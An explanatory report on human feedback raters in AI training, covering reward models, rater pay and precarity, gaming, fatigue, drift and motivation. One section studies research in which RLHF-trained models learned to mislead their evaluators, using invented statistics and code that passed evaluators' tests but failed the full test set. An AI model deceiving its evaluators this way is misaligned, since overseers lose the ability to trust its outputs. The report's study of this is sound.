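# Keeping human feedback raters motivated in AI training without inviting gaming

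## What do feedback raters do, and why does their motivation matter?

The language model behind an AI chatbot first learns to write from a very large body of text. People then judge samples of its answers, and the developer uses those judgments to train the model to give more answers like the ones they rated well. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A feedback rater is a person who judges, compares or corrects AI outputs to help a developer train or test a model. A rater pool is the group of raters a project can draw on over time.

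Rating is long, repetitive work, and much of it has no answer key. Nobody can look up which of two condolence letters is better, for example. The developer therefore depends on raters to keep reading carefully throughout a project. Employers try to secure that attention with pay, monitoring and scores, but these also give raters a reason to look attentive whether or not they are. How much this matters depends on how careless judgments affect training.

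### From a comparison to a trained model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) breaks the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and training the AI model against the reward model.

Raters most often compare two AI responses and judge which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's introductory book on the method, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Raters often also mark how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce this to a simple choice before training. The preferred response need not be correct, because the model can still learn something from which of two wrong responses is less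 wrong.

A reward model is a model that learns from human judgments to predict how a rater would score a response. The standard way to fit one to comparisons rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response gets a number, its reward, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the rewards:

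P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The formula is easier to handle in terms of odds, because the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins equals r(A) − r(B). If the two rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The model has to learn which features of text tend to win, since it will later score responses that no rater has seen, and memorizing verdicts on particular pairs would help little with those.

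In the last step, the AI model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the AI model from changing too much from its starting version. No person reads the answers at this point. The reward model takes the raters' place and reproduces any bad habits it learned from them.

Developers then repeat the process because, according to Lambert, ratings work best when they concern text from the current model or a closely related one. As the model changes, old ratings become less useful and the developer needs new ones. He describes a typical purchase from a data vendor as about six weeks of weekly batches, at around $500,000 for a small contract. The buyer discards more of the early batches than the later ones, because the two sides are still calibrating. Such a project benefits from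 raters who have learned the instructions and stay attentive.

### Who the raters are in late 2026

Raters once came mostly from general crowd-work platforms and outsourcing firms. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 report that roughly half of the people it worked with were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Crowd workers still do simple labeling, and some developers hire their own annotators. Professionals have joined them more recently. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) dates the spread of these "white-collar" gigs to 2026.

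Most of the experts work for an intermediary and never deal with the AI developer. bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the brokers that supply companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report that relies largely on Mercor's figures, gives pay of $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. Pay also differs between platforms for the same kind of work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' tally of rates advertised on 4 December 2026, found that the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for roles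 open to US residents. Advertised rates can also overstate what workers earn. Dagens PS reports one firm's offer of €26 an hour for labeling in Swedish alongside workers' accounts of earning close to €3.

AI models now do part of the judging. In some fields no judge is needed, because a program can check whether code runs or a sum is right. In others, a developer can ask one AI model to compare another's answers. How the work is divided between people and machines for the latest models is not public, and Lambert calls the balance unknown, but he says much of the remaining human effort goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do.

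The fullest account of that remaining work is *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese text of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. It draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Some write rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer to a given request must contain. Others grade the rubrics, use them to judge a chatbot's answers, or write the ideal answer. Some write "stumpers", requests that a current model will fail. One group spent 16-hour days inventing emails, meeting minutes and forecasts for a fictional company, so that a second group could use them to get a model to make mistakes. Projects have code names, and managers call the data's buyer only "the client".

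A careless mistake can do more harm in a rubric than in a comparison, which is only one vote among thousands. A bad line in a rubric affects every answer that a person or AI model grades with it, and other raters' votes don't offset the mistake, so it persists unless a reviewer catches it. The shift toward expert work therefore probably makes each person's attention more important, even as it reduces the number of plain comparisons.

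### What the model learns from and what the rater is paid on

Every rating project produces two sets of numbers. The training signal is the ratings, which are used to train the AI model. The rater score is any measure that an employer uses to pay, promote, keep or dismiss a rater, such as speed, agreement with colleagues, or accuracy on hidden test questions (items with known answers mixed into the ordinary work). Raters often have to guess how their score is calculated. In a passage that Longreads reprinted, Dzieza wrote that earning decent money depends partly on satisfying "each platform's unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

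Workers in these accounts complain most about being measured on speed. A communications specialist told bianet that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she wasn't paid for any assignment that ran over. 科技迷M's text describes contractors whose software logged their time to the second and displayed a query if they stopped typing for a few minutes.

Time on a task is easier to measure than the quality of a judgment, which makes gaming possible. Gaming means raising one's rater score in ways that do not improve the training signal or that damage it. A retail specialist in the same text saw her time allowance for a task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She then switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot what question would defeat them. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports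 that a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal the company had caught contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. These are anecdotes, one of them from a company defending its surveillance, and they do not show how common the practice is.

Raters' honest mistakes can do the same harm to the model as gaming, but they don't count as gaming. The term also excludes cases where an AI model exploits its raters' weak spots, which researchers call reward hacking.

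### Random clicks and shared shortcuts

Different kinds of carelessness have very different effects on the rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose careful raters prefer the better of two particular answers 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so the fitted gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

If 30% of the ratings come from people who click at random, half of those ratings will favor the better answer by chance. The observed rate becomes 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.90.

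Suppose instead that the same 30% of ratings always go to the longer answer. Length and a confident tone are shortcut cues, easily seen features that a rater can use in place of judging. If the worse answer is longer, none of these ratings go to the better answer, and the better answer's share falls to 0.7 × 80% = 56%. Once more than 37.5% of ratings follow length, that share drops below half and the reward model gives the worse answer the higher score. At 40%, for example, the share is 48%.

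| Ratings of this pair | Share preferring the better answer | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% random | 71% | 0.90 |
| 30% pick the longer, worse answer | 56% | 0.24 |
| 40% pick the longer, worse answer | 48% | −0.08 |

Random clicking raises the developer's costs, because establishing the winner with the same confidence takes two to three times as many comparisons at 71% as at 80%. With enough comparisons, the better answer always comes out ahead. The gap stays compressed at 0.90 however many ratings the developer collects, so recovering the full strength of the preference also requires knowing how many clicks were random. More data does not average out a shared shortcut, so buying more ratings from the pool in the last row only makes the developer surer of the wrong order.

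The damage also extends to other pairs. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in half of all pairs. In those pairs, the 30% of raters who follow length raise the rate of picking the better answer to 86%. A reward model fitted to both kinds of pair gives about 1.03 for being the better answer and 0.79 for being the longer one. During training, padding an answer therefore raises its reward roughly three quarters as much as improving it does, and padding is much easier.

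Developers can correct for length to some extent because it is countable, and Lambert says verbosity is among the biases they can more easily detect and reduce in training. He is less hopeful about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, since raters like flattery for reasons their instructions are unlikely to mention.

Worse, the rater score may not reveal the shortcut at all. Suppose the employer scores raters on how often they agree with a colleague drawn at random from this same pool. If careful raters make their errors independently, a careful rater agrees with the colleague about 63% of the time, and a rater who always picks the longer answer agrees about 65% of the time. The employer would then reward the rater using the shortcut slightly more than the careful one.

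The percentages are invented to show the mechanism, and real pools of raters will be less neat. But Casper and colleagues point out that paying raters per item gives them a reason to cut corners, and that mistakes can be correlated across raters. Raters can also make the same mistake without being lazy. In one case the paper describes, researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp in the images. Every rater saw the same misleading picture, so more raters would not have helped.

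### Evaluators who tried and still missed the errors

If a reward model picks up weaknesses that human raters share, training against it should produce answers that exploit them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks where the researchers knew the right answer but an evaluator would need a lot of work to find it. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

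The researchers trained small models of about seven billion parameters and had people evaluate output on 250 questions per task from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. For the reading task, they hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes per answer. For programming, they used 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts, with $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. In programming, pay ranged from $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence down to $1 for a wrong one.

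After training, people approved of the answers more often while the answers were hardly more correct. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, rose steeply:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
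| Reading, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models had become better at arguing for wrong answers. Their arguments followed a single line of reasoning and cited invented statistics that looked authoritative. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. One program passed all four tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

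No human judgment went into training the programming model. Too few human ratings of programs existed to fit a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for human approval. This seems a fair substitute, because it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63). The models are also tiny by 2026 standards, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in a current system. Still, the evidence comes from people paid to rate AI outputs, unlike most research on motivating workers.

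The checks on effort bear most directly on the question of motivation. The researchers had already dropped applicants who were careless in a trial round or who blindly agreed with the model. Those who remained used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The reward model in the first row of the table came from evaluators who had no time limit and were told to do their best. Conscientious raters with a financial incentive to be right still passed most of the wrong reading answers. When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, the false positive rate rose far less, which suggests that the training signal caused much of the increase. To get a better signal, a project has to give its raters enough time and means to check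 an answer, as well as a reason to care about it.

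## How long do raters stay, and does their work get worse over time?

Most projects need raters to work carefully for weeks or months, and a pool's ratings can change in several ways over that time. Raters tire within a session and usually recover with rest. Their standards can drift over weeks, so that an answer they would have scored 6 in March gets a 7 in April. Attrition, the loss of raters over time, can change the pool's average quality even if everyone who stays works as before. Developers need to know which of these is happening because rest helps tired raters but doesn't correct drift, which may need retraining, and neither replaces raters who have left.

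### How an average can rise while nobody improves

A manager who tracks only a rater pool's average accuracy can miss a decline in individual raters' work, because the average rises when weaker raters quit. Suppose a pool has 50 raters who are right 90% of the time and 50 who are right 70% of the time, and all of them do the same amount of work. The pool's accuracy is 80%. If half of the weaker raters quit, it rises to (50 × 90% + 25 × 70%) / 75 = 83.3%, although nobody has improved. If everyone who stayed had also grown a little careless and lost two percentage points, the average would still have risen to 81.3%.

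If half of the stronger raters had left instead, accuracy would have dropped to 76.7% without anyone doing worse work.

Comparing each rater only with their own earlier work removes the effect of changes in who belongs to the pool. The 75 raters who stayed averaged 83.3% both before and after the others left, so their change is zero. This comparison still misses anyone who quit because their work was getting worse.

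### Crowd workers whose accuracy held for months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, compared people with themselves on a large scale. They used nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for small payments. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers. They lived in the United States, could earn about $6 an hour, and had an approval rating of 95% on the site. The researchers then looked at everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks and followed each person from first task to last:

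| Task | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

On average, a worker's accuracy changed by about three points, up or down. The checkers also got faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4. Hata and colleagues concluded that workers settle early on a way of doing the task and stick to it, though they had expected clear signs of fatigue.

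Selective dropout can't have kept these figures flat by changing the mix of workers, because the researchers compared the same people at the start and end of their work. But the 100-task cutoff excludes three quarters of the people who described images and about 95% of those who did the other tasks. Someone who got bored after 60 tasks, turned careless and left does not appear in the table. Each person's record also ends when they decide to stop, so a worker who quits as soon as their work gets worse leaves a record with almost no decline.

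Mechanical Turk workers could stop whenever they liked, so the finding is a weaker guide to feedback raters who can't. Suppose 100 workers all start at 90% accuracy, and 40 of them would fall to 80% if they kept working. If those 40 stop as soon as they notice themselves slipping, every worker's record stays at 90%. If they keep working because they need the money, the group's accuracy falls to 86%.

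Most of these "long-term" workers also spent fairly little time on the tasks. The median person in the image-description group completed 349 tasks, which took about 23 hours. Only the top 1% worked something like full-time, for roughly 45 eight-hour days.

That top 1% was about 27 people, who averaged 5,455 tasks each and did nearly a quarter of all the image-description tasks. If the work in a rating project were divided the same way, about a quarter of the training signal would reflect the tastes of a couple of dozen people. Losing one of them would remove more ratings than losing two hundred of the casual workers who made up most of the pool.

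The researchers in this study mostly measured accuracy by agreement with the majority verdict of other workers. That seems safe enough for simple questions about pictures. They checked 1,000 verdicts by hand and agreed with 98.2%, and six months later new workers reached the same majority verdict on 99.3% of a sample of 15,000. The measure is much less safe for long answers from an AI model, where most raters may rely on the same shortcut.

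A finer measure did show some decline. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in workers' image descriptions, and from 60.7% to 54.0% in their questions. Most people's writing changed little, but about 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions fell back on generic sentences that fitted almost any picture. Their accuracy didn't suffer, because the sentences were still true. In AI feedback, the closest equivalents are rubrics and written reasons for a verdict. A rubric line that every answer satisfies may be correct, but it doesn't help tell good answers from bad.

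### A stricter standard made people leave

The workers might have been steady only because they had learned how much quality the employer would accept. To test this, Hata and colleagues varied the accuracy they required. They gave 1,134 workers sets of 58 yes-or-no judgments about image descriptions. Each set contained three hidden test questions, and the researchers accepted or rejected the set based on the worker's last 30 test answers. Some workers had to meet a 96% threshold, which allowed one mistake in 30, and others a 70% threshold, which allowed eight. Some could see their rating and the threshold, while others learned only whether each set had passed.

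Accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and neither the bar nor its visibility had a statistically significant effect on it. Under the 70% bar, accuracy was 93.6% for workers who could see their rating and 93.3% for those who couldn't. Under the 96% bar, it was 95.2% and 94.2%. The groups differed greatly in who stayed, however. Of the 267 workers who could see a 96% bar, 200 stopped working once their rating fell below it. Almost everyone who could see a 70% bar kept working after their rating dipped, and many climbed back above 96%.

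One weakness of the accuracy comparison is that it covered only people who had done more than five tasks, roughly 670 of the 1,134, so it leaves out those who quit soonest. The group with the highest average accuracy also had the sharpest early dropout, and if less accurate people were more likely to quit, that would raise the group's average.

A strict, visible standard seems to have worked mainly as a filter. That may suit an employer who can easily replace raters, but it is expensive when the raters are tax lawyers. The hidden test questions here were also deliberately obvious. One asked whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress, so a low score was a fair sign of inattention. When raters compare two AI responses and the right choice is contested, low scorers may just disagree with the answer key.

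The same consistency made workers predictable. Among people who wrote at least 200 sets of questions and answers, the average of the first five sets, about 20 minutes' work, predicted accuracy over the last tenth of their tasks to within 3.4 points. Guessing that everyone would perform at the group average gave an error of 6.9 points. A short paid trial could be a sensible way to choose raters for simple, repetitive judgments. But the test covered only people who stayed, and a five-task trial for rubric writing would take much longer because each task takes several hours.

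### Tired raters and rare errors

Workers on Mechanical Turk could rest or switch to another task whenever they got bored, so their steady accuracy is not evidence that raters can stay accurate without breaks or variety.

Hata and colleagues review earlier research that gives more reason for concern. The US Air Force found that airmen's thinking and physical condition kept deteriorating over long mandatory shifts. Other researchers found that people misjudge how much rest they need, return too soon, and then do worse. Other work suggests that fatigue depends more on motivation than on total hours. If so, the autonomy and competence that self-determination theory emphasizes may matter as much as shift length.

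This evidence supports scheduled breaks only indirectly. A rater who can't tell when she has rested enough might do better with a fixed break than with a free choice, provided she doesn't lose pay for it. At present, raters often do. In the English text of Dzieza's feature, posted under the title *你可能會是下個目標* ("You may be the next target"), a screenwriter he calls Mimi complained that she couldn't charge for going to the toilet, making coffee or stretching a sore back. Such terms give raters a reason to skip breaks they know they need.

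Monotony is a particular problem when almost every item is fine. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem the difficulty people have staying alert when they audit AI systems' actions for rare failures. It invites proposals for reducing that difficulty.

A simple accuracy score would make matters worse because it can rank a careless reviewer above a careful one. If 5 items in every 1,000 are bad, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.5% of the time. A reviewer who reads everything, catches four of the five bad items and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones is right 98.9% of the time.

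Ordinary comparisons avoid part of this problem because the rater has to pick one of two responses and cannot simply approve everything. Checking an answer against a rubric is closer to auditing, and will probably become more so as models improve, because there will be fewer mistakes to find.

### Do raters' standards drift?

The most direct evidence on drift comes from people rating AI outputs, though each rated only a few. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in their own fields, then seven more after a median of 23 days. This gave 7,938 ratings across nine scales. An AI system produced six of the ideas in each round. The seventh was a human-written idea from a recent paper in the participant's field, and it was the same both times. Participants did not know it would be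 repeated.

Participants scored the repeated idea 0.44 points higher on average in the second round, on a scale from 0 to 10. The rise may be chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01, P = 0.121). Individual participants' scores were much less steady than the small average change suggests. The intraclass correlation was 0.586, where 1 means everyone repeated their own score exactly and a value close to 0 means the two scores were unrelated. By the paper's estimate, one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confident that their view of the idea had really changed.

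Zhang and colleagues call this drift, but their numbers are better evidence of inconsistency. Drift means that standards move in some direction, and steady drift should produce larger changes over longer gaps, but the length of the gap had no significant effect. The time of day, the idea's position in the survey and the quality of the ideas before it also had no significant effect. The study therefore gives no sign that task order matters much within a survey of 20 to 30 minutes, but it was small, with one repeated idea per person, and could easily have missed moderate effects. The participants' priorities also seem to have stayed the same, since the weight they gave to originality, clarity and other qualities in their overall scores did not change significantly.

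If a rater becomes half a point more generous to everything, both responses in a comparison gain half a point, so the rater still picks the same one and the training signal from that comparison doesn't change. The shift becomes a problem when a developer compares scores from different months.

Zhang and colleagues had this problem. They adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first round of ratings, then used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. The new set scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the score of an idea left unchanged between rounds rose by 0.44. After the researchers subtracted each participant's own change on that idea, the difference between the sets was −0.16. This estimate is noisy, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real improvement remains possible.

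Inconsistency does affect comparisons. The study estimates that a single score is typically off by about 1.6 points. If a rater scored two responses separately, with independent and normally distributed errors of that size, the better response would score higher only 67% of the time when it was truly one point better, and 81% of the time when it was two points better. Reading the responses side by side probably removes some of the error, and much of the rest should average out over many raters, as random clicks do.

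These participants were specialists reading AI-generated text in their own fields, so they resemble today's expert raters more closely than Mechanical Turk workers do. But each rated only 14 ideas, which is far less repetition than a rating job involves, and raters' standards may change differently over thousands of items.

A project could borrow the method by putting an old comparison back into each rater's queue every few weeks. The check doesn't require a known correct answer, so it works for condolence letters as well as arithmetic. It detects inconsistent judgment but can miss bad judgment, since a rater who always picks the longer response would pass every time.

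### Projects that end without warning

Someone else often decides whether a rater stays. A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya liked her first project at Mercor, writing prompts and rubrics, and thought the pay was very good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. The next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. She took it and worked until she could no longer stay awake. Within a couple of weeks she had gone from enjoying the job to being exhausted by it, for reasons that had little to do with her attitude to the work.

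On that second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone dropped what they were doing to grab as many as possible before the tasks ran out. Mimi's managers told her for five weeks that a project was about to begin. When it did, it came with extra requirements and shorter time limits. Her colleagues swapped tips for staying awake because nobody could tell them how long the tasks would last. Unlike the Mechanical Turk workers, people in this position can't stop when they feel tired, because there may be no tasks left when they return.

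Pay can change just as suddenly. A graphic designer in the same feature was tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour, along with about 5,000 other people. Mercor had told them the work would last until the end of the year but ended it in early November. An email then invited them to a new project, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour. The company had also closed the support and help channels and switched off direct messages between workers.

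Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, demands rose while time limits and pay shrank. Former managers at data companies told him this happens because new firms treat workers well to lure them from rivals, and conditions then get worse as the firms compete for eight-figure contracts from about half a dozen AI companies.

Other accounts are similar. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter named Fowler says that seven projects on four platforms hired and then dropped her between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, recounts a documentary interview with a philosophy PhD who learned by group message, two weeks after her first project, that her contract was ending. The communications specialist who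 told bianet about her shrinking time allowance also said that her project's workforce tripled at about the same time, so more people competed for each task. Some raters stay longer. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes a video editor who had been working on various Mercor projects for about six months.

Some interruptions to raters' work start outside the intermediary. Meta paused all its work with Mercor after hackers breached Mercor, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Intermediaries can also go out of business, as Perrigo (2026) reported of the annotation firm Sama in November 2026 in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Some turnover also comes with the job because, as Dzieza observes in a passage that Longreads reprinted, any particular gig lasts only until machines can imitate the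 work. A developer whose model can already summarize contracts well has no reason to keep paying people to rate the summaries, however good the raters are.

None of these accounts measures how the interruptions affect ratings. They come largely from workers who agreed to talk to a journalist, and nobody compared their work with that of raters on stable contracts. Still, irregular work could plausibly have the opposite effect to Hata and colleagues' 96% bar on which raters stay. A doctor with a full practice has little reason to wait five weeks for a project, so the people with the best alternatives may leave first. If they are also the best raters, the pool falls from 80% to 76.7% in the dropout example. Those who remain may be unable to afford to stop when they tire. Vermes cites a study in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills the previous year. But needing the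 money doesn't make someone a poor judge, and one of Dzieza's interviewees knew award-winning producers and directors who were living on this work.

To tell how long raters stay, we would need to know how many of a project's raters remain after one month and after six, and how many of the others quit, failed a check or lost the project. Hata and colleagues give partly comparable figures for crowd work. About 10% of their workers were still active in the last week of data collection, and in the experiment fewer than 10% continued to the fiftieth task. Mercor's published numbers are headcounts. Mint reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and the company told Dzieza that about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. The weekly figure would be the same whether those people stayed all year or Mercor replaced most of them every month.

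## Do autonomy, support for competence and a sense of purpose keep raters engaged?

A data company often cannot promise its raters that a project will last, but it decides how much say they have over their tasks and hours, how to train them, what feedback they get on their judgments, and whether they learn what the work is for. Psychologists have good reasons to expect these choices to affect how long people stay interested. Experiments support this less strongly than theory does, partly because most of them followed people for only minutes or hours.

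### Three needs and a scale of motives

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which starts from three needs. Autonomy is the sense that you are acting by choice. Competence is the sense that you can do a task well and are getting better at it. Relatedness is feeling connected to other people. According to the theory, people stay motivated when an activity meets these needs, and come to depend on outside pressure when it doesn't.

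A rating project might support autonomy by letting a rater choose her hours or skip answers about subjects she doesn't know. It might support competence by showing her worked examples and telling her which of her judgments were wrong. Connection comes mostly from colleagues, though she may also get some from knowing who benefits from her work.

Deci and Ryan also rank motives by how far people act for reasons of their own. Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers*, set out the ranking, from no motivation at all to interest in the task itself:

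| Motive | Reason for making an effort | How a rater might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | None | I don't know why I still log in |
| External regulation | Gaining a reward or avoiding a punishment | They'll drop me if my score falls |
| Introjected regulation | Avoiding guilt or feeling worthy | I'd be ashamed to hand in sloppy work |
| Identified regulation | Serving a personal goal | This could get me a job in AI |
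| Integrated regulation | Acting on settled values | A doctor should care whether medical advice is right |
| Intrinsic motivation | Interest or enjoyment | I like picking arguments apart |

People can also come to accept a reason that began as outside pressure, a process psychologists call internalization. A rater may at first check an answer's citations only because a reviewer will mark her down if she doesn't. After catching a few invented sources, she may decide the check matters, and she will probably keep doing it when no reviewer is looking. Internalization is the theory's main attraction for AI feedback, since a developer can review only a small share of the judgments it buys.

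The evidence on whether the motives form a single scale is inconsistent, according to Posch and colleagues. Chemolli and Gagné found that motives differ more in kind than in degree, while Howard and colleagues found that they share a common factor but that each also has something distinct. A manager who combined them into one "motivation score" would therefore lose information. For example, a rater can care a great deal about both the money and the work.

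### What crowd workers say motivates them

Questionnaires about ordinary jobs fit crowd work badly. One standard item asks whether people make an effort because they might lose their job, but crowd workers have no job to lose, so Posch and colleagues changed it to the risk of being offered too few tasks. They tried two existing questionnaires, each on about 400 US workers, and then built their own, the Multidimensional Crowdworker Motivation Scale. Respondents rate possible reasons for putting effort into their tasks from 1 to 7, with three reasons for each of six motives. The scale leaves out integrated regulation and splits external regulation into material rewards and other people's approval.

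*A Cross-Country Comparison of Crowdworker Motivations* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2017) reports results from a motivation scale given to workers in ten countries on CrowdFlower, a platform for very small tasks. Removing spam left 401 to 722 people in each country. US workers gave material rewards the highest average score (5.86), followed by intrinsic motivation (5.28) and personal goals (3.38). Every other motivation scored below 2.

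Workers in Brazil, Russia, Mexico, India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Venezuela scored higher than US workers on both material rewards and intrinsic motivation. Dividing a pool into people who are there for the pay and people who enjoy the work therefore seems too simple.

These are the reasons people give, however, and their answers depend on how they are asked. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) cites an earlier Mechanical Turk survey that found the opposite pattern, with 41% of US workers but only 20% of Indian workers saying they did tasks for fun. A study by Antin and Shaw may explain the difference. They used indirect questioning to detect answers people give to look good, and found that Indian workers overstated their sense of purpose and understated how much they worked for fun, while US workers overstated every reason on the list.

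Motives also vary within a single region. Ter Hoeven and her team interviewed 137 European data workers and found many different motivations, according to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*. Only about 8% of the workers in that research depended completely on data work as their main income, and another group seemed not to need the money. None of these surveys links motives to rating quality, so a project can use them to help decide what to offer its raters, but not to predict whose judgments will be good.

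### Autonomy: hours, tasks and the right to skip

Raters seem to value flexible hours more than any other form of autonomy. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Respondents liked working from home and setting their own schedules, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. Flexibility sometimes made paid work possible for people with an illness, a disability or small children.

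That flexibility depends on work being available. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for time when they had none. A rater who can log in whenever she likes but has to watch the queue all day has little control over her time.

The right to skip an item affects the training signal more directly. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized AI answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers. She is right about 90% of the 80 in her field and 55% of the other 20, which is barely better than chance. If she rates everything, her accuracy is 83%. If she skips the 20 and they go to a colleague who is right about 90% of them, accuracy on the whole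 set is 90%.

Skipping can also be a form of gaming. A rater paid by the item gains by skipping anything long, which leaves the difficult answers to the raters least able to refuse them. In the survey, more than 60% of workers said they at least occasionally skipped a task because the time allowance was too short, and 33% said they did so frequently every week. Some of those skips probably kept rushed judgments out of the training data, and the time limit was to blame for them. A project can get some idea of why a rater skips by checking whether the skips are mostly on unfamiliar subjects or on long answers.

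Few experiments have tested autonomy. *Role of Intrinsic Motivation in User Interface Design to Enhance Worker Performance* (Kaveti and Akbar, 2020) describes one relevant result from crowd work on disaster response. Workers on a fixed payment usually did more when the employer set no minimum amount of work, and they said they had carried on out of interest. Raters can respond this way only if their tasks are interesting enough. The result also concerns only the amount of work people did, and no one has tested whether autonomy makes raters better at judging AI answers.

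### Competence: practice, feedback and a live score

In an experiment, Kaveti and Akbar tried to make Mechanical Turk workers feel more capable. The workers marked rockfish, starfish and sponges in underwater photographs, where the animals look unlike the pictures in books. One batch of 150 photographs came with basic instructions, while another came with a practice test made from real photographs, including difficult cases, and a short text about conserving marine species.

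After discarding photographs with duplicate labels, the researchers compared 142 from the basic version with 139 from the improved one. The improved version produced more accurate outlines (p = 0.012) and fewer errors (p = 0.0002). The paper's rank totals imply that a randomly chosen photograph from the improved version would have better outlines than one from the basic version about 59% of the time and fewer errors about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

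Workers' feelings changed more than their accuracy. On the same measure, people who used the improved version reported feeling more competent about 74% of the time and enjoying the task more about 76% of the time. A manager relying on a satisfaction survey would have overestimated how much the labels had improved.

The experiment can't show what caused either change. Workers had to reach a minimum score on the practice test before they could start, so the test removed weak workers as well as training the others, and the experiment introduced the conservation text at the same time. A fish also has a correct outline, whereas worked examples in AI feedback often teach raters what the developer prefers. This helps raters to be consistent, but it also leads them to share the developer's blind spots.

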